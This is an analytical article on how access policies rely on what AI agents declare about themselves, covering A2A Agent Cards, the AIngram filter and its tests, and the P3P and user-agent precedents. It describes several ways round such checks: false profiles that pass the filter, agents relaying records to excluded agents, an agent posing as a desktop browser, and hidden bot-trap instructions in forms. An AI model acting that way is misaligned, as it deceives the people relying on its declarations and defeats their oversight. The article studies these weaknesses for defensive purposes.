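# Self-Declared Agent Identity and Purpose in Access Policies: What Credentials, Attestation, Reputation and Auditing Can Add

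## What AI agents declare about themselves and who relies on it

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that acts on someone's behalf with some autonomy. It may look up records, call other programs, send messages or spend money. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and that others can hold responsible for it. When agents of different operators share a system, each side has to decide what the other may read, receive or do, often with little information except what the other side declares.

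A declaration is any statement that an agent or its operator makes about the agent and that another system relies on. It can cover attributes such as the operator's name, the model behind the agent, the purpose of a request, the handling of data, and the country where the agent runs. For example, a hospital's record system might release blood-test results to any agent whose operator is a research institute and whose purpose is research. Software can apply that rule correctly and still give the results to an advertiser if the advertiser's agent declares that it works for a research institute.

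The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets agents with different owners communicate. Google released it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, reports in *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) that more than 150 organisations back it. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to shopping, where a buyer's agent and a merchant's agent exchange messages about products, prices and delivery.

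A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. The client, which is the agent requesting work, receives a card, a task number and status reports, but sees nothing of the remote agent's tools, memory, model or plan (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers).

### An Agent Card on its way

The card is a short text file in which an operator describes its agent, using named fields in JSON format. Version 1.0 of the protocol defines fourteen fields and requires eight: name, description, network addresses, version, technical capabilities, input formats, output formats and skills. The field that names the organisation behind the agent is optional.

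The sample card in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is for an invented route planner from "Example Geo Services Inc." It lists three network addresses, specifies that callers sign in through Google, and describes two skills, traffic-aware routing and personalised maps, with sample requests for each.

Suppose a haulage firm's assistant needs another agent to plan a route for tomorrow's deliveries. The planner's operator has written its card and put it at a fixed path on the operator's own web domain. The assistant fetches the card from there, finds it in a catalogue, or already has it in a configuration file. It copies the card's free text into the context of its own language model, which uses that text to judge whether the planner suits the job. If it does, the assistant sends the planner the task, including the delivery addresses. No person has to check any of these steps.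 The model relies mainly on the listed skills, and Ghumare tells developers that the sample requests are "closer to product copy than to documentation". The assistant relies on the card, and so do people who never see it, such as the customers whose addresses have gone to another company.

Nobody has to check an agent's card before it reaches a client. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes the card as a digital "business card", and like a business card, it is written by the party it describes. The owner of a catalogue may vet the entries, but the protocol has no standard registry, as Ghumare notes in the guide's second part. An operator may sign the card to protect the text against tampering, but *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) points out that a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims. The paper adds that the specification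 gives clients no binding guidance on judging a card's trustworthiness, beyond checking that the fields have the right form. When Google donated the protocol, it listed trustworthy agent identity, governance policy and reputation among the topics for further standards to complement A2A.

Some false claims become apparent when a client uses the agent. If the card says that the agent can stream its results piece by piece and it cannot, the client finds out at the first attempt. A bad route is visible on the map, but nothing in the result shows what happens to the delivery addresses afterwards. The declarations that matter most to a holder of sensitive data are the purposes for which the agent will use the data, how long it will keep them, and in which country it will process them, and none of the card's fourteen fields covers these. An operator can put such promises in the free-text description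 or in an extension, an add-on that the protocol permits.

The number of cards in use is hard to estimate. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected only 310. The true number is probably higher, because such a probe finds only the cards that operators leave open at a public address, and firms that connect known partners can keep theirs private. Even so, encounters between agents whose operators don't know each other are probably rare today.

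### Rules that turn on attributes and purposes

A client uses a card to choose a partner. The agent or database that receives the client's request must decide what the client may access. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe access control as deciding which resources an agent may reach, which operations it may perform and under what conditions. A2A requires a server to authenticate every request but leaves the rest of this decision to the server's developer.

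The simplest access rule is a list of names. Attribute-based access control replaces the list with a true-or-false test on properties, called the policy predicate, for instance "the operator is a hospital, and it processes the data inside the European Union". This is useful in an open system because the test can admit a stranger whom nobody has put on a list. However, the result can be no more reliable than the attribute values the test uses.

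Purpose-based access control adds one more input. The requester states what it wants the data for, and the system compares this declared purpose with the purposes that the data's owner allows. Soteria, a system for managing users' data rights, shows the mechanism in full. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Soteria*, give the example of a patient, Bob, who will share an abnormal result for PSA, a protein that doctors measure in prostate screening, with one medical centre and for research only. With r for the requester and p for the purpose, Bob's agreement amounts to this:

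> If r = Stanford Medical Center and p = research, and if PSA ≥ 2, release age, ethnicity and PSA.

Soteria enforces the agreement by rewriting every database query before it runs. Suppose the medical centre asks for the name, age and PSA of all patients, for research. Soteria removes the name, because Bob's agreement does not include it, and adds a condition so that the query returns Bob's row only if r, p and the PSA value all meet his terms. Each patient's agreement adds a similar condition for that patient's row. The result provably contains nothing the agreements forbid.

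The p in this proof is the purpose that arrives with the request, which may not be the requester's real purpose. Fu and colleagues say that Soteria verifies neither the requester's identity nor the purpose of the access. They leave both to the software that carries the request, which could, for example, issue a medical requester one access token for clinical work and another for research, based on a business agreement. If the requester later uses the data for something else, the provider can use Soteria's records to establish that the requester is at fault. This does not undo the disclosure of Bob's result, and because the records cover only queries to the database, evidence of what the requester did afterwards has to come from somewhere else.

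Under guarantees of this type, the system never breaks the policy as long as its inputs are true. In 2020, Fu and colleagues had application users and companies in mind as the requesters, so the gap is older than today's AI agents.

The same dependence can arise without a new request. In a publish-subscribe system, participants register for a kind of message, and an intermediary forwards each new message that matches. If the messages are sensitive, the intermediary has to choose which subscribers to notify, and it may do so based on what they have declared about themselves.

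### Who is speaking, and whether it is true

Authentication establishes who is acting. A border officer can learn a traveller's name and nationality from a genuine passport, but the passport is no evidence that the traveller's stated reason for visiting is true. Similarly, an agent that proves it holds the right cryptographic key has shown which key holder is asking, but this doesn't make its declared purpose any more reliable.

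*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues more broadly that every current mechanism authenticates the container of an identity (a token, a certificate, a signed card) but not its content (the model's weights, the standing instructions that limit the agent's job, the intent behind its next action). This is somewhat too strong for program code, since one of the systems the paper describes can check a fingerprint of the program's image before issuing a certificate. The claim seems right about intent, because an agent with perfect credentials can depart from its mandate just after presenting them if someone slips new instructions into its input or the model makes a mistake.

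Many organisations have not yet taken the first step of treating agents as identities in their own right. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% do so, while 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another. A shared key does not identify which agent is making a request.

Zhou and Zhang also distinguish information that helps with a decision from the authority to make it. A trusted directory may supply the right address for a report, but it has no authority to approve sending the report there. A declared purpose is information too, so a rule that opens a database to any requester that declares "research" in effect lets the requester approve its own request. Their survey lists what each mechanism depends on. Systems that check explicit rules depend on the fidelity of the rules and the accuracy of the predicates.

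### Which attributes anyone could check

Some attributes are far easier to check than others. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

| Attribute | What a relying system could ask for | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a key or domain | A fresh signature, or a file placed on the domain | Whether the holder stole it |
| Legal identity of the operator | An entry in a company register, or a signed statement from someone who has examined the documents | How carefully the examiner looked, and what has changed since |
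| Model and code | A fingerprint of the running software, signed by the hardware | How the software will behave on a given input |
| Place of processing | Evidence that ties the machine to a site | Whether copies leave the site |
| Present purpose | The instruction or contract behind the request | What the operator or agent actually intends |
| Future use of data | A promise now, records later | Conduct on machines that the relying system never sees |

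A computer can verify control of a key by calculation in a fraction of a second. To establish legal identity, someone has to check documents, and the relying system then trusts whoever checked them.

Model and code are less clearly defined attributes. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model from the agent, which they define as a particular configuration of that model, including its instructions and permitted tools. Two deployments of the same weights share one model identity but may behave quite differently. The configuration can change at any time, and hostile text in the agent's input can subvert it, without any change to the model. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training data and intended use, contains no cryptographic guarantee that the model now running is the one described. Otsuka and colleagues also treat the running process and the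 authority that a person or organisation has delegated to the agent as two separate identities. A certificate for the process shows which program is running but not what it will do next.

The place of processing is still a fact at the time of the request, but data are easy to copy, so a true answer may soon be out of date.

The last two attributes, purpose and future use, are different in kind. A delegated permission that leads back to a named person is decent evidence of what that person authorised, but weaker evidence of purpose. Zhou and Zhang note in another context that users typically state a goal and the agent picks the concrete operations as it goes along, so two routes to the same goal may touch different records and different outside services. A purpose that was true when the agent declared it can therefore stop fitting what the agent does an hour later, even if nobody lied. Even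 with a formal definition of acting for a purpose, the relying system would have to observe the agent's conduct to apply it. Future use has not happened yet when the system decides whether to grant access, and it will usually happen on someone else's computers.

### Six grounds for trusting an agent

Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, sort the grounds on which one agent might trust another into six. They place the Agent Card under "claim", and remark that signing protects a claim in transit while its truth remains unverified. No single ground is enough, they conclude, and they would make actions with serious consequences depend on proof and stake, with the others in support. Theirs is a comparison of designs, without experiments, so the ranking rests on argument. The six are:

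- *Brief*: a signed credential, typically from a third party that vouches for some attribute.
- *Claim*: the agent's own description of its identity, abilities and policies.
- *Proof*: cryptographic or hardware evidence of what software ran or what it did.
- *Stake*: a deposit that the agent's side loses if someone establishes misconduct.
- *Reputation*: ratings and reports from those who have dealt with the agent before.
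- *Constraint*: technical limits on what the agent can do, whatever it has declared.

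## How a notification filter uses declarations

AIngram is an open-source knowledge base for AI agents. Agents contribute short records, other agents review them, and subscribers are notified when a new record concerns a subject they follow. In *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (March 2026), Steven Johnson, the independent researcher who built AIngram, describes the filter that chooses which subscribers to notify. The filter depends on what agents declare about themselves, and Johnson says it ensures compliance only "conditional on truthful agent declarations".

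Some databases that search by meaning already control access. Milvus, for example, grants access to whole collections based on each user's role. Johnson points out that such systems assume a known group of users whom the application has already authorised. AIngram is meant for agents from many providers, each with its own way of handling data, so its filter compares every record with every interested agent's profile.

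### The notification rule

A subscription consists of an agent, a description of a subject and a similarity threshold. A language model converts the description and every record into embeddings, which are lists of 1,024 numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. An agent can therefore follow a subject without guessing which words future records will use.

When a record passes review, the system applies this rule to the subscriptions:

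> NOTIFY = SEMANTIC and POLICY and CURATION

SEMANTIC is true if the record's embedding is close enough to the subscription's. The agent chooses the threshold, for example 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. CURATION is true if the record has the status "active", which means that it has passed review. POLICY compares the terms attached to the record with the agent's declared profile, and it is true only if five conditions all hold:

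- *Handling level:* s ≤ h, where s is the record's sensitivity and h is the handling level that the agent declares, both from 1 to 5.
- *Direct marketing:* if the contributor has opted out of direct marketing, p ≠ marketing, where p is the agent's declared purpose.
- *Training:* if the contributor has opted out of model training, t = 0, where t is 1 for an agent that declares that it uses data for training and 0 for one that declares that it does not.
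- *Scientific use:* if the contributor has opted out of scientific research, p ≠ scientific.
- *Jurisdiction:* j is in J, where j is the place where the agent declares that it processes data and J is the set of places that the record allows.

The declared purpose can be scientific, marketing or mixed. Johnson ties the marketing and research conditions to Articles 21 and 89 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and the training condition to Article 53 of the EU's AI Act. Because the conditions are independent, a developer can add another for a new legal requirement without changing the others.

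### A drug-safety record and a marketing agent

In Johnson's example from pharmaceutical research, the subscribing agent is a drug company's marketing system. It subscribes to the subject "drug interaction adverse effects", and a contributor adds a record about "unexpected pharmacological contraindications". The two phrases share no words, but their meanings are close, so SEMANTIC is true. The contributor allows scientific research but has opted out of direct marketing.

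If the agent's profile gives its purpose as "marketing", the second condition fails and the agent gets no notification. If the operator changes that word to "mixed", the condition holds, even though the agent is still a marketing system. The system then sends the notification, provided the agent meets the record's other terms. The operator only has to make this change once, because AIngram applies the policy constraints in the agent's profile to all its subscriptions.

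Johnson adds that the same record might carry a training opt-out, a restriction to the EU and a minimum handling level. The table traces such a record to an agent that meets none of these terms. The sensitivity of 3 and the agent's details are invented for the example.

| Condition | Record's terms | Agent's true profile | Result | Agent's false profile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling level | 3 or higher | 1 | Fails | 5 | Passes |
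| Direct marketing | Opted out | Marketing | Fails | Mixed | Passes |
| Training | Opted out | Trains models | Fails | No training | Passes |
| Scientific use | Allowed | Marketing | Passes | Mixed | Passes |
| Jurisdiction | EU only | United States | Fails | EU | Passes |

The false profile in the table is the best one available, and the operator can work it out from the rule without seeing any records. No record has a sensitivity above 5, so an agent that declares level 5 always passes the first condition. An agent that declares no training always passes the third. "Mixed" is neither "marketing" nor "scientific", so it always passes both purpose conditions. This profile therefore passes four of the five conditions for every record, whatever its contributor chose.

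Only the jurisdiction condition still depends on the record. An agent declares a single jurisdiction, so if some records allow only the EU and others only the United States, no single profile satisfies them all. The operator can declare the jurisdiction allowed by most of the records it wants.

### Truthful agents with mixed purposes

The filter can fail to apply an opt-out even when an agent truthfully declares its purpose as "mixed". For example, a drug company may use one agent both to follow safety research and to prepare sales campaigns. The marketing condition excludes only agents whose purpose is exactly "marketing", so this agent receives records whose contributors opted out of direct marketing. If a contributor has opted out of both marketing and research, the filter excludes agents that do only one of these but still notifies an agent that does both.

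A filter could reasonably let such agents through. An opt-out limits what an agent may do with a record, and an honest operator could use the record for research while keeping it out of its marketing campaigns. The three values also don't cover every purpose. An agent that helps doctors choose a treatment does neither research nor marketing, and "mixed" is probably the closest option its operator has. But the contributor then relies on the operator to keep its uses of the data separate, and the filter has no information about whether it does.

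A stricter rule would let each agent declare a set of purposes and refuse the agent if the contributor has excluded any of them. The drug company's agent would then lose records from contributors who allow research but exclude marketing. Its operator could split it into two agents, or leave marketing out of the declaration and keep receiving everything. Leaving it out would at least make the declaration false, which someone might later prove, whereas under Johnson's rule the operator gets the same records with a truthful declaration.

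### Testing the filter

Johnson tested the filter with PASA, a benchmark that runs a simulated population of agents against the live AIngram system. PASA contains 1,000 synthetic records from medicine, finance, AI safety, climate science and cybersecurity, with sensitivity levels and opt-outs that follow each field's conventions. The 50 agents have one to three subscriptions each, 93 in total, with a similarity threshold of 0.7. Their handling levels are spread evenly from 1 to 5, and their purposes are spread evenly over the three values.

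For every record, Johnson separately computed which subscribers the rule allows and compared the result with the notifications the system sent. When the system matched by meaning alone, it sent 158 notifications, 78 of which violated the terms of a record. With the policy conditions switched on, it sent all 80 permitted notifications and no others.

This is good evidence that the program follows the rule, and Johnson claims no more than that. The policy check is a fixed series of yes-or-no comparisons, so any score below 100% would have meant a programming error. The 78 violations in the unfiltered run are weaker evidence about real knowledge bases, because the number depends on the mix of records and agents that Johnson chose.

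He also ran an ablation, a test that switches parts of a system off to see what each contributes. It used a sample of 200 records and the same 93 subscriptions:

| Policy conditions in use | Notifications | Violations | Share of violations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 309 | 223 | 0% |
| Handling level | 188 | 102 | 54.3% |
| Handling level and direct marketing | 159 | 73 | 67.3% |
| The same two and training | 142 | 56 | 74.9% |
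| All five | 86 | 0 | 100% |

Johnson concludes that no single condition is enough, and the table supports this at least for the handling level, which on its own leaves 102 violations. The percentages are a weaker guide to how much each condition matters relative to the others, because he added them in a fixed order. A notification that breaks both the handling level and the marketing opt-out counts only towards the handling level. If he had started with marketing, its share would probably have been larger. The counts also don't fit those of the main test. This test produced 309 unfiltered notifications from 200 records, while the main test produced 158 from 1,000. The two tests must have differed in some way that Johnson doesn't explain, so their figures should not be combined.

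Matching a record took less than 5 milliseconds with 500 subscriptions. The policy check added almost nothing, because it only compares values that the system has already stored. Johnson expects that with 10,000 subscriptions or more, the index that finds similar texts may start to miss some matches, so agents would not receive some notifications they were entitled to. These misses could not cause a policy violation, because every match the index does find still has to pass the policy check.

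Johnson also takes the declared profiles as given in the adversarial tests. In one test, the system rejects agents that try to subscribe above their declared handling level. Another uses 50 highly sensitive records, 35 of which would have reached agents with too low a level without the policy conditions. The filter stopped all 35. In both tests, the system would have treated an agent that falsely declared level 5 as an authorised subscriber.

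### What 100% compliance measures

In Johnson's test, the filter takes the agent's profile as input, and violations are counted against that same profile. The simulated agents have no real purpose that could differ from the declared one. If a marketing agent declares "mixed", its additional notifications count as permitted and the compliance rate stays at 100%.

Suppose all 50 agents submit the best false profile, and every record allows the jurisdiction they declare. The filter then lets all 158 matching notifications through. Compliance is 100% when measured against the declared profiles, but only 80 of the 158 notifications (50.6%) comply given what the agents really are, the same as with no filter.

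Let d be the profile that an agent declares, a its true profile, and c the record. The system guarantees that POLICY(d, c) is true for every notification it sends. The contributor wants POLICY(a, c) to be true, which follows if d and a are the same. This is the conditional guarantee in Johnson's paper.

The filter can still protect contributors when a declaration is slightly wrong. If an agent could handle level 4 records but declares level 2, it misses some records, but contributors lose no protection. Errors are dangerous when they make the agent look more suitable than it is. An operator who is unsure of the handling level can therefore be cautious by declaring the lower one. An operator who is unsure of the purpose may well choose "mixed" because it sounds non-committal, but it is the most permissive of the three values.

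How far true compliance falls depends on how many agents misdeclare, which Johnson did not measure. The following calculation is an illustration by this article's author and does not come from his paper. Suppose that a share m of the agents use the best false profile, that the others are truthful, and that the 78 violations fall evenly across all agents. The filter then sends the 80 permitted notifications and 78m that it should have blocked, so that

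> true compliance = 80 / (80 + 78m)

| Share of agents that misdeclare (m) | Notifications sent | True compliance | Compliance against declared profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | about 88 | 91% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 119 | 67% | 100% |
| 1 | 158 | 50.6% | 100% |

The even spread is a generous assumption, because liars are likely to be the agents that the filter would otherwise block most often. A marketing agent with a low handling level gains much more from lying than an agent whose true profile already satisfies most records. If the lying tenth of agents accounted for half of the 78 violations, true compliance would be 67%, not 91%. The 80 "permitted" notifications may also include some sent to truthful mixed agents about records closed to marketing. If those count as violations, compliance would be below 100% even if no agent lied.

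Johnson describes misdeclaration as a rational norm violation, in which an agent breaks a rule after weighing the benefit against the risk of detection. In AIngram as he describes it, the filter does not check for false profiles, and the benefit of lying is immediate, since a marketing agent that lies receives more records than an honest rival. He calls misdeclaration the main remaining security risk and treats verifying declarations as a separate problem for other systems. That division of engineering work is sensible, but a contributor who reads "100% policy compliance" could easily take it as a promise about who will see the record.

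Encrypting the records would not remove the problem. Johnson compares his filter with SAMEP, an earlier design for encrypted memory that agents share, and grants that SAMEP's security guarantees are stronger. But an encrypted system must also decide which agents receive a key. If it relies on declared purpose, an agent that falsely declares an accepted purpose gets a key.

### Mislabelled records and relayed data

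The filter also relies on the agent that contributes a record to declare the record's sensitivity, opt-outs and permitted jurisdictions. If a contributor labels a patient's case history as sensitivity 1 when it should be 4, the filter will send it to agents that declare level 1, even if they all declare their level truthfully. Setting labels too high is harder to notice. A contributor who labels everything 5 keeps harmless records from most agents, but Johnson's test would still show that all authorised content arrived, because the labels define what is authorised.

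The paper is also unclear about how the system treats blank fields. In one place Johnson says the opt-outs have permissive defaults, so a contributor who doesn't mention marketing has not restricted it. Elsewhere he says the system assumes the worst about undeclared fields. A marketing agent would receive a record with a blank marketing field under the first reading, but presumably not under the second.

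Johnson relies on review to guard against wrong labels. The CURATION condition ensures that ordinary subscribers are notified only about reviewed records. In a separate run, 40 of 189 notifications would have concerned unreviewed records without it. But reviewers may check a record's accuracy and pay little attention to its label, and Johnson did not test how many wrong labels they catch. AIngram also offers review subscriptions, which notify an agent as soon as someone proposes a record. The system then has only the contributor's own label to go by, so a case history with too low a label may reach unsuitable reviewers before anyone can correct the label. Johnson suggests as future work that a rule engine or an AI monitor check labels before records enter the review queue.

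An agent can relay a record without a false label or profile. A research agent that truthfully qualifies for the drug-safety record can receive it and pass it to the marketing agent that the filter excluded. AIngram's access log would show only a proper delivery to the research agent, because the second transfer takes place between the two agents. Johnson rates this kind of collusion as hard to detect.

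*End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026), an individual draft still in progress, proposes an extension to A2A in which the sending agent puts its data in a signed envelope that states the purpose of the disclosure and can include an expiry date. The receiving software must refuse any envelope whose purpose is not on its own list of permitted purposes, and it must not use the contents for any purpose other than the one stated. In AIngram, by contrast, the recipient states the purpose.

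Chapman acknowledges that a recipient who has decrypted the message can ignore all of this, but claims that the signature turns "an undetectable breach into an attributable one". That seems somewhat optimistic for relayed data. The envelope proves which terms the sender set, but someone still has to discover the breach. If ten agents received the same record and a copy turns up without its envelope, the copy doesn't show which of them passed it on.

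Johnson summarises the threats to his own system as follows:

| Attack | Consequence | Defence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribing above the declared level | Unauthorised access | Rejection when the agent creates the subscription | None, if the system enforces it |
| Misdeclaring the agent's profile | The agent bypasses the policy | Reputation and audits | Requires monitoring |
| Mislabelling a record's sensitivity | Delivery to the wrong agents | Review | Requires robust review |
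| Relaying records to other agents | Unauthorised sharing | Access logs | Hard to detect |
| Flooding the system with notifications | Loss of service | Limits on the rate | The limits may hinder legitimate use |

Johnson proposes three defences against misdeclaration: monitoring what agents do while they run, making subscription privileges depend on an agent's reputation, and auditing agents automatically at regular intervals. He has implemented none of them. He also proposes profiles that change with an agent's behaviour, so that the system would adjust the agent's subscriptions without a new declaration. All of these need evidence of how agents behave, which AIngram's own records would rarely provide.

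### The Agent Data Handling Policy and A2A

These profiles take their vocabulary from the Agent Data Handling Policy (ADHP), a specification that Johnson also wrote. His paper cites version 0.2, from 2025. ADHP defines machine-readable declarations, including processing levels from "open" to "zero-trace" and opt-outs from training, direct marketing and scientific research. AIngram uses the same format for the terms attached to records.

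Such a vocabulary is more useful if agents elsewhere adopt it, and A2A's Agent Cards would be an obvious place for it. In March 2026 Johnson reported that a proposal to add ADHP declarations to the cards was under discussion as issue 1606 in A2A's public code repository. Opening an issue is an early step that any community member may take. A project maintainer must then agree to sponsor the proposal before it can become an experimental extension. To make an extension official, A2A's steering committee must approve it by majority vote, with at least half of its voting members present.

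A June 2026 copy of A2A's guide to extensions lists four examples, and ADHP is not among them. This suggests the proposal had made little progress by then, although the list is not complete. It is unclear whether a maintainer has sponsored the proposal since.

Operators need not wait for a vote, because anyone may define and publish an extension. The guide mentions that an extension could add structured data about an agent's GDPR compliance to a card. Gomes Marques's *Governance metadata in A2A Agent Cards, shipping the superset* describes a private extension from the vendor Asqav, with fields for how long data may be kept and whether others may reuse or share it. The agent signs these statements with its own key, so the signature adds no outside check.

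Gomes Marques also found that a yes-or-no field is too vague for use between organisations. One reader takes "no derivative works" as a ban on training, another as a ban on fine-tuning, and a third as a ban on putting the material into a product. Asqav's extension therefore includes a link to the full licence. Johnson's training condition is also a yes-or-no field. An operator that stores records for a chatbot to look up, without changing the model, might honestly declare "no training" to a contributor who meant to exclude that use.

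In June 2025 the lawyer Steven Roosa objected, in Data Protection Report's *The biggest AI privacy problems no one is talking about*, that Agent Cards had no fields for privacy and that a server "can lie with impunity" on them. Adding ADHP would largely meet the first objection, but it would not stop a server from lying. Under A2A's guide, developers should validate any new fields rigorously and treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted input. A program that follows this advice can reject a handling level of 7 or a misspelt purpose. But it will accept "zero-trace" from an agent that keeps a copy of everything, because the entry is correctly formatted.

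## False and mistaken declarations in practice

Johnson did not measure how often operators misdeclare. The closest evidence comes from the web, where sites and browsers have long made decisions based on what the other declares. A false declaration can come from an operator who wants access, from the agent itself, from an outsider who uses a trusted name, or from an honest mistake. The choice of remedy depends on the source, because a penalty may deter an operator who lies but does little about one who has misunderstood the form.

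### Privacy statements that browsers relied on

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2002, let software act on websites' declared data practices two decades before AIngram. A site could describe its privacy policy in a machine-readable file and send a compact version with each cookie. The compact version consisted of short codes called tokens. For example, TEL meant that the site used the data for telemarketing, and NID meant that it collected nothing that identified the visitor.

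Internet Explorer versions 6 to 8 used these tokens to filter cookies. By default, the browser blocked a cookie from a third party, such as an advertising network, if it came without a compact policy or if the policy stated that the third party collected identifying data without giving the visitor a choice. Blocking a cookie could break part of a site or deprive its owner of data, so owners had a good reason to send a policy that passed. The browser could not check whether the policy was true.

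Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, or 34%. They counted only errors that a program can detect in the tokens themselves: nonexistent tokens, missing required tokens, and tokens that contradict each other. A false policy with valid tokens therefore counted as correct, so the true share of inaccurate policies was probably higher. The 11,176 faulty policies came from a smaller number of separate decisions, because some companies put the same policy on many sites. The domain tripod.com alone accounted for 23% of the faulty policies. The error rate by domain was 24%.

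Some of the errors look innocent. Administrators swapped letters, writing OPT for OTP, or used a token that had appeared only in early drafts of the standard. Others combined NID with the token for e-mail addresses, perhaps because they didn't realise that an e-mail address identifies a person. But Leon and colleagues concluded that most of the errors came from administrators who wanted to get their cookies past Internet Explorer and gave no thought to accuracy. Four of the policies they found show how little this took:

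| Compact policy | Where it appeared | Error in the tokens | Accepted by Internet Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMZN | amazon.com | Not a valid token | Yes |
| DSP LAW | facebook.com | Required tokens missing | Yes |
| CAO PSA OUR | 2,756 sites | Required tokens missing | Yes |
| NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM | 4,360 sites | None | Yes |

Internet Explorer searched only for token combinations it classed as unsatisfactory. It ignored unrecognised tokens and did not check for required ones, so it accepted 98% of the faulty policies. AMZN worked much like "mixed" in AIngram, as a value that no prohibition covers.

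The third policy in the table came from Microsoft's support pages, which recommended it as a workaround for a cookie problem in Internet Explorer. The fourth came from a blog post at the publisher O'Reilly, whose author promised that it "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting". This fourth policy contains no detectable error, so the sites that copied it are not among the 34%. Leon and colleagues checked 30 of these sites by hand. Fifteen had no readable privacy policy, and at the other fifteen the privacy policy did not match the tokens. The 30 sites were not a random sample, since almost half came from the domains with the most copies. If all 4,360 copies were inaccurate, the share of faulty policies would rise from 34% to 47%.

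These copied policies fall somewhere between lies and honest mistakes. An administrator who pastes in a line from Microsoft's help pages to repair a broken site may never learn what the tokens mean, but the policy still misleads visitors. A clear warning may discourage such copying. One popular question-and-answer site gave an example policy but warned readers that their own policy had to be truthful, and Leon and colleagues found no copies of that example. This is only one case, and the example may have reached fewer people.

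Outside oversight did little to keep the policies accurate. TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites, had certified 3,417 sites at the time. Of these, 391 sent compact policies, and 134 of those had errors. The error rate was again 34%, so visitors could not use a seal to judge whether a compact policy was correct. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against any company over a deceptive one.

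Leon and colleagues expected companies to correct their errors if Internet Explorer started rejecting faulty policies, but thought harder-to-detect errors might then become more common. That increase seems likely. A stricter format check would have stopped AMZN, but its owner could have switched to the O'Reilly policy the same day.

### User-agent strings and robots.txt

When a browser requests a page, it sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser and its version. The browser's maker decides what the string contains, and the site cannot directly verify it.

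Site operators can also use a file called robots.txt to ask automated programs not to visit certain pages. The file doesn't enforce these requests, so an operator who wants to keep a program out has to block it by other means. The file also identifies programs by the names they declare, so a rule against one crawler has no effect on the same crawler under a different name.

Misleading user-agent strings are much older than AI agents. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla engineer, explains how they arose. Many sites search the string for a familiar name and switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Browser makers responded by including the names that sites search for, so Chrome's string contains "Mozilla" and "Safari", the names of rival browsers. Vivaldi, which is built on the same open-source code as Chrome, mostly sends Chrome's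 string.

A person whose Vivaldi browser identifies itself as another browser gets a working page and harms nobody. But when sites penalise browsers for giving their real names, browser makers stop giving them, and the user-agent string becomes less useful to every site that reads it.

AI agents may face the same incentive. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces two e-mails whose senders describe themselves as autonomous AI agents. One sender, "Tenner", says it had 24 hours to earn a few dollars online and was under orders never to claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. It reports that it began every post by stating that it was an AI, and that sites refused declared and undeclared bots alike. Tenner concludes that "every incentive in that design points toward concealment". A person could have written the e-mail, so it is itself an unverified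 declaration. The argument holds whoever wrote it, at least for sites that turn away all automation, because an agent gains nothing there by being honest and may get in if it hides.

The second e-mail describes how a few sites have stopped relying on declarations. Its sender looked at 257 servers of the discussion network Lemmy where new members fill in an application. Eight of the forms contained a hidden trap, such as an instruction telling bots to ignore the questions and give the answer to a sum. A language model that follows the instruction reveals itself as a bot. The sender expects the traps to work only until models learn to ignore them.

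### A borrowed name and a hidden agent

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports two cases from autumn 2026 that together show both kinds of false identity in its title. Both cases come from Cequence, a security company that sells protection against bots.

In one week of October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer AI agent. All of them went to the sign-in page, and all returned errors. Attackers were using the agent's name while testing stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. This false traffic was about one and a half times all the genuine agent traffic that Cequence counted across five industries that week. If the marketplace had admitted visitors because of this name, it would have let in mostly attackers. Blocking the name would have shut out real customers' agents. Signed web requests, which use the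 operator's key to authenticate each visit, are meant to prevent this kind of impersonation.

In the other case, a real agent identified itself as an ordinary browser. In September, a day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on the sites of a large telephone company. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitors appeared to be desktop browsers, and they signed in, passed the second security check, looked at bills and put devices into shopping carts.

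A browser update exposed the automated traffic. The company's human customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while its share of the suspicious traffic rose from almost nothing to 98% in about 48 hours. This suggests that a single operator had updated all its browsers together. Cequence rated more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

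The update is good evidence that one party managed the browsers. The evidence linking them to the newly launched agent is weaker, because it depends on timing and Cequence names neither the platform nor the telephone company. Cequence also has a commercial interest in showing that declared names are unreliable. Its figures are useful examples, but they don't show what share of all agent traffic is mislabelled.

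In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% only read pages or compared products. About one visit in seven involved signing in, booking, buying or managing an account. Mislabelling appears to be most dangerous in those visits, because an impostor could take money or control of the account.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

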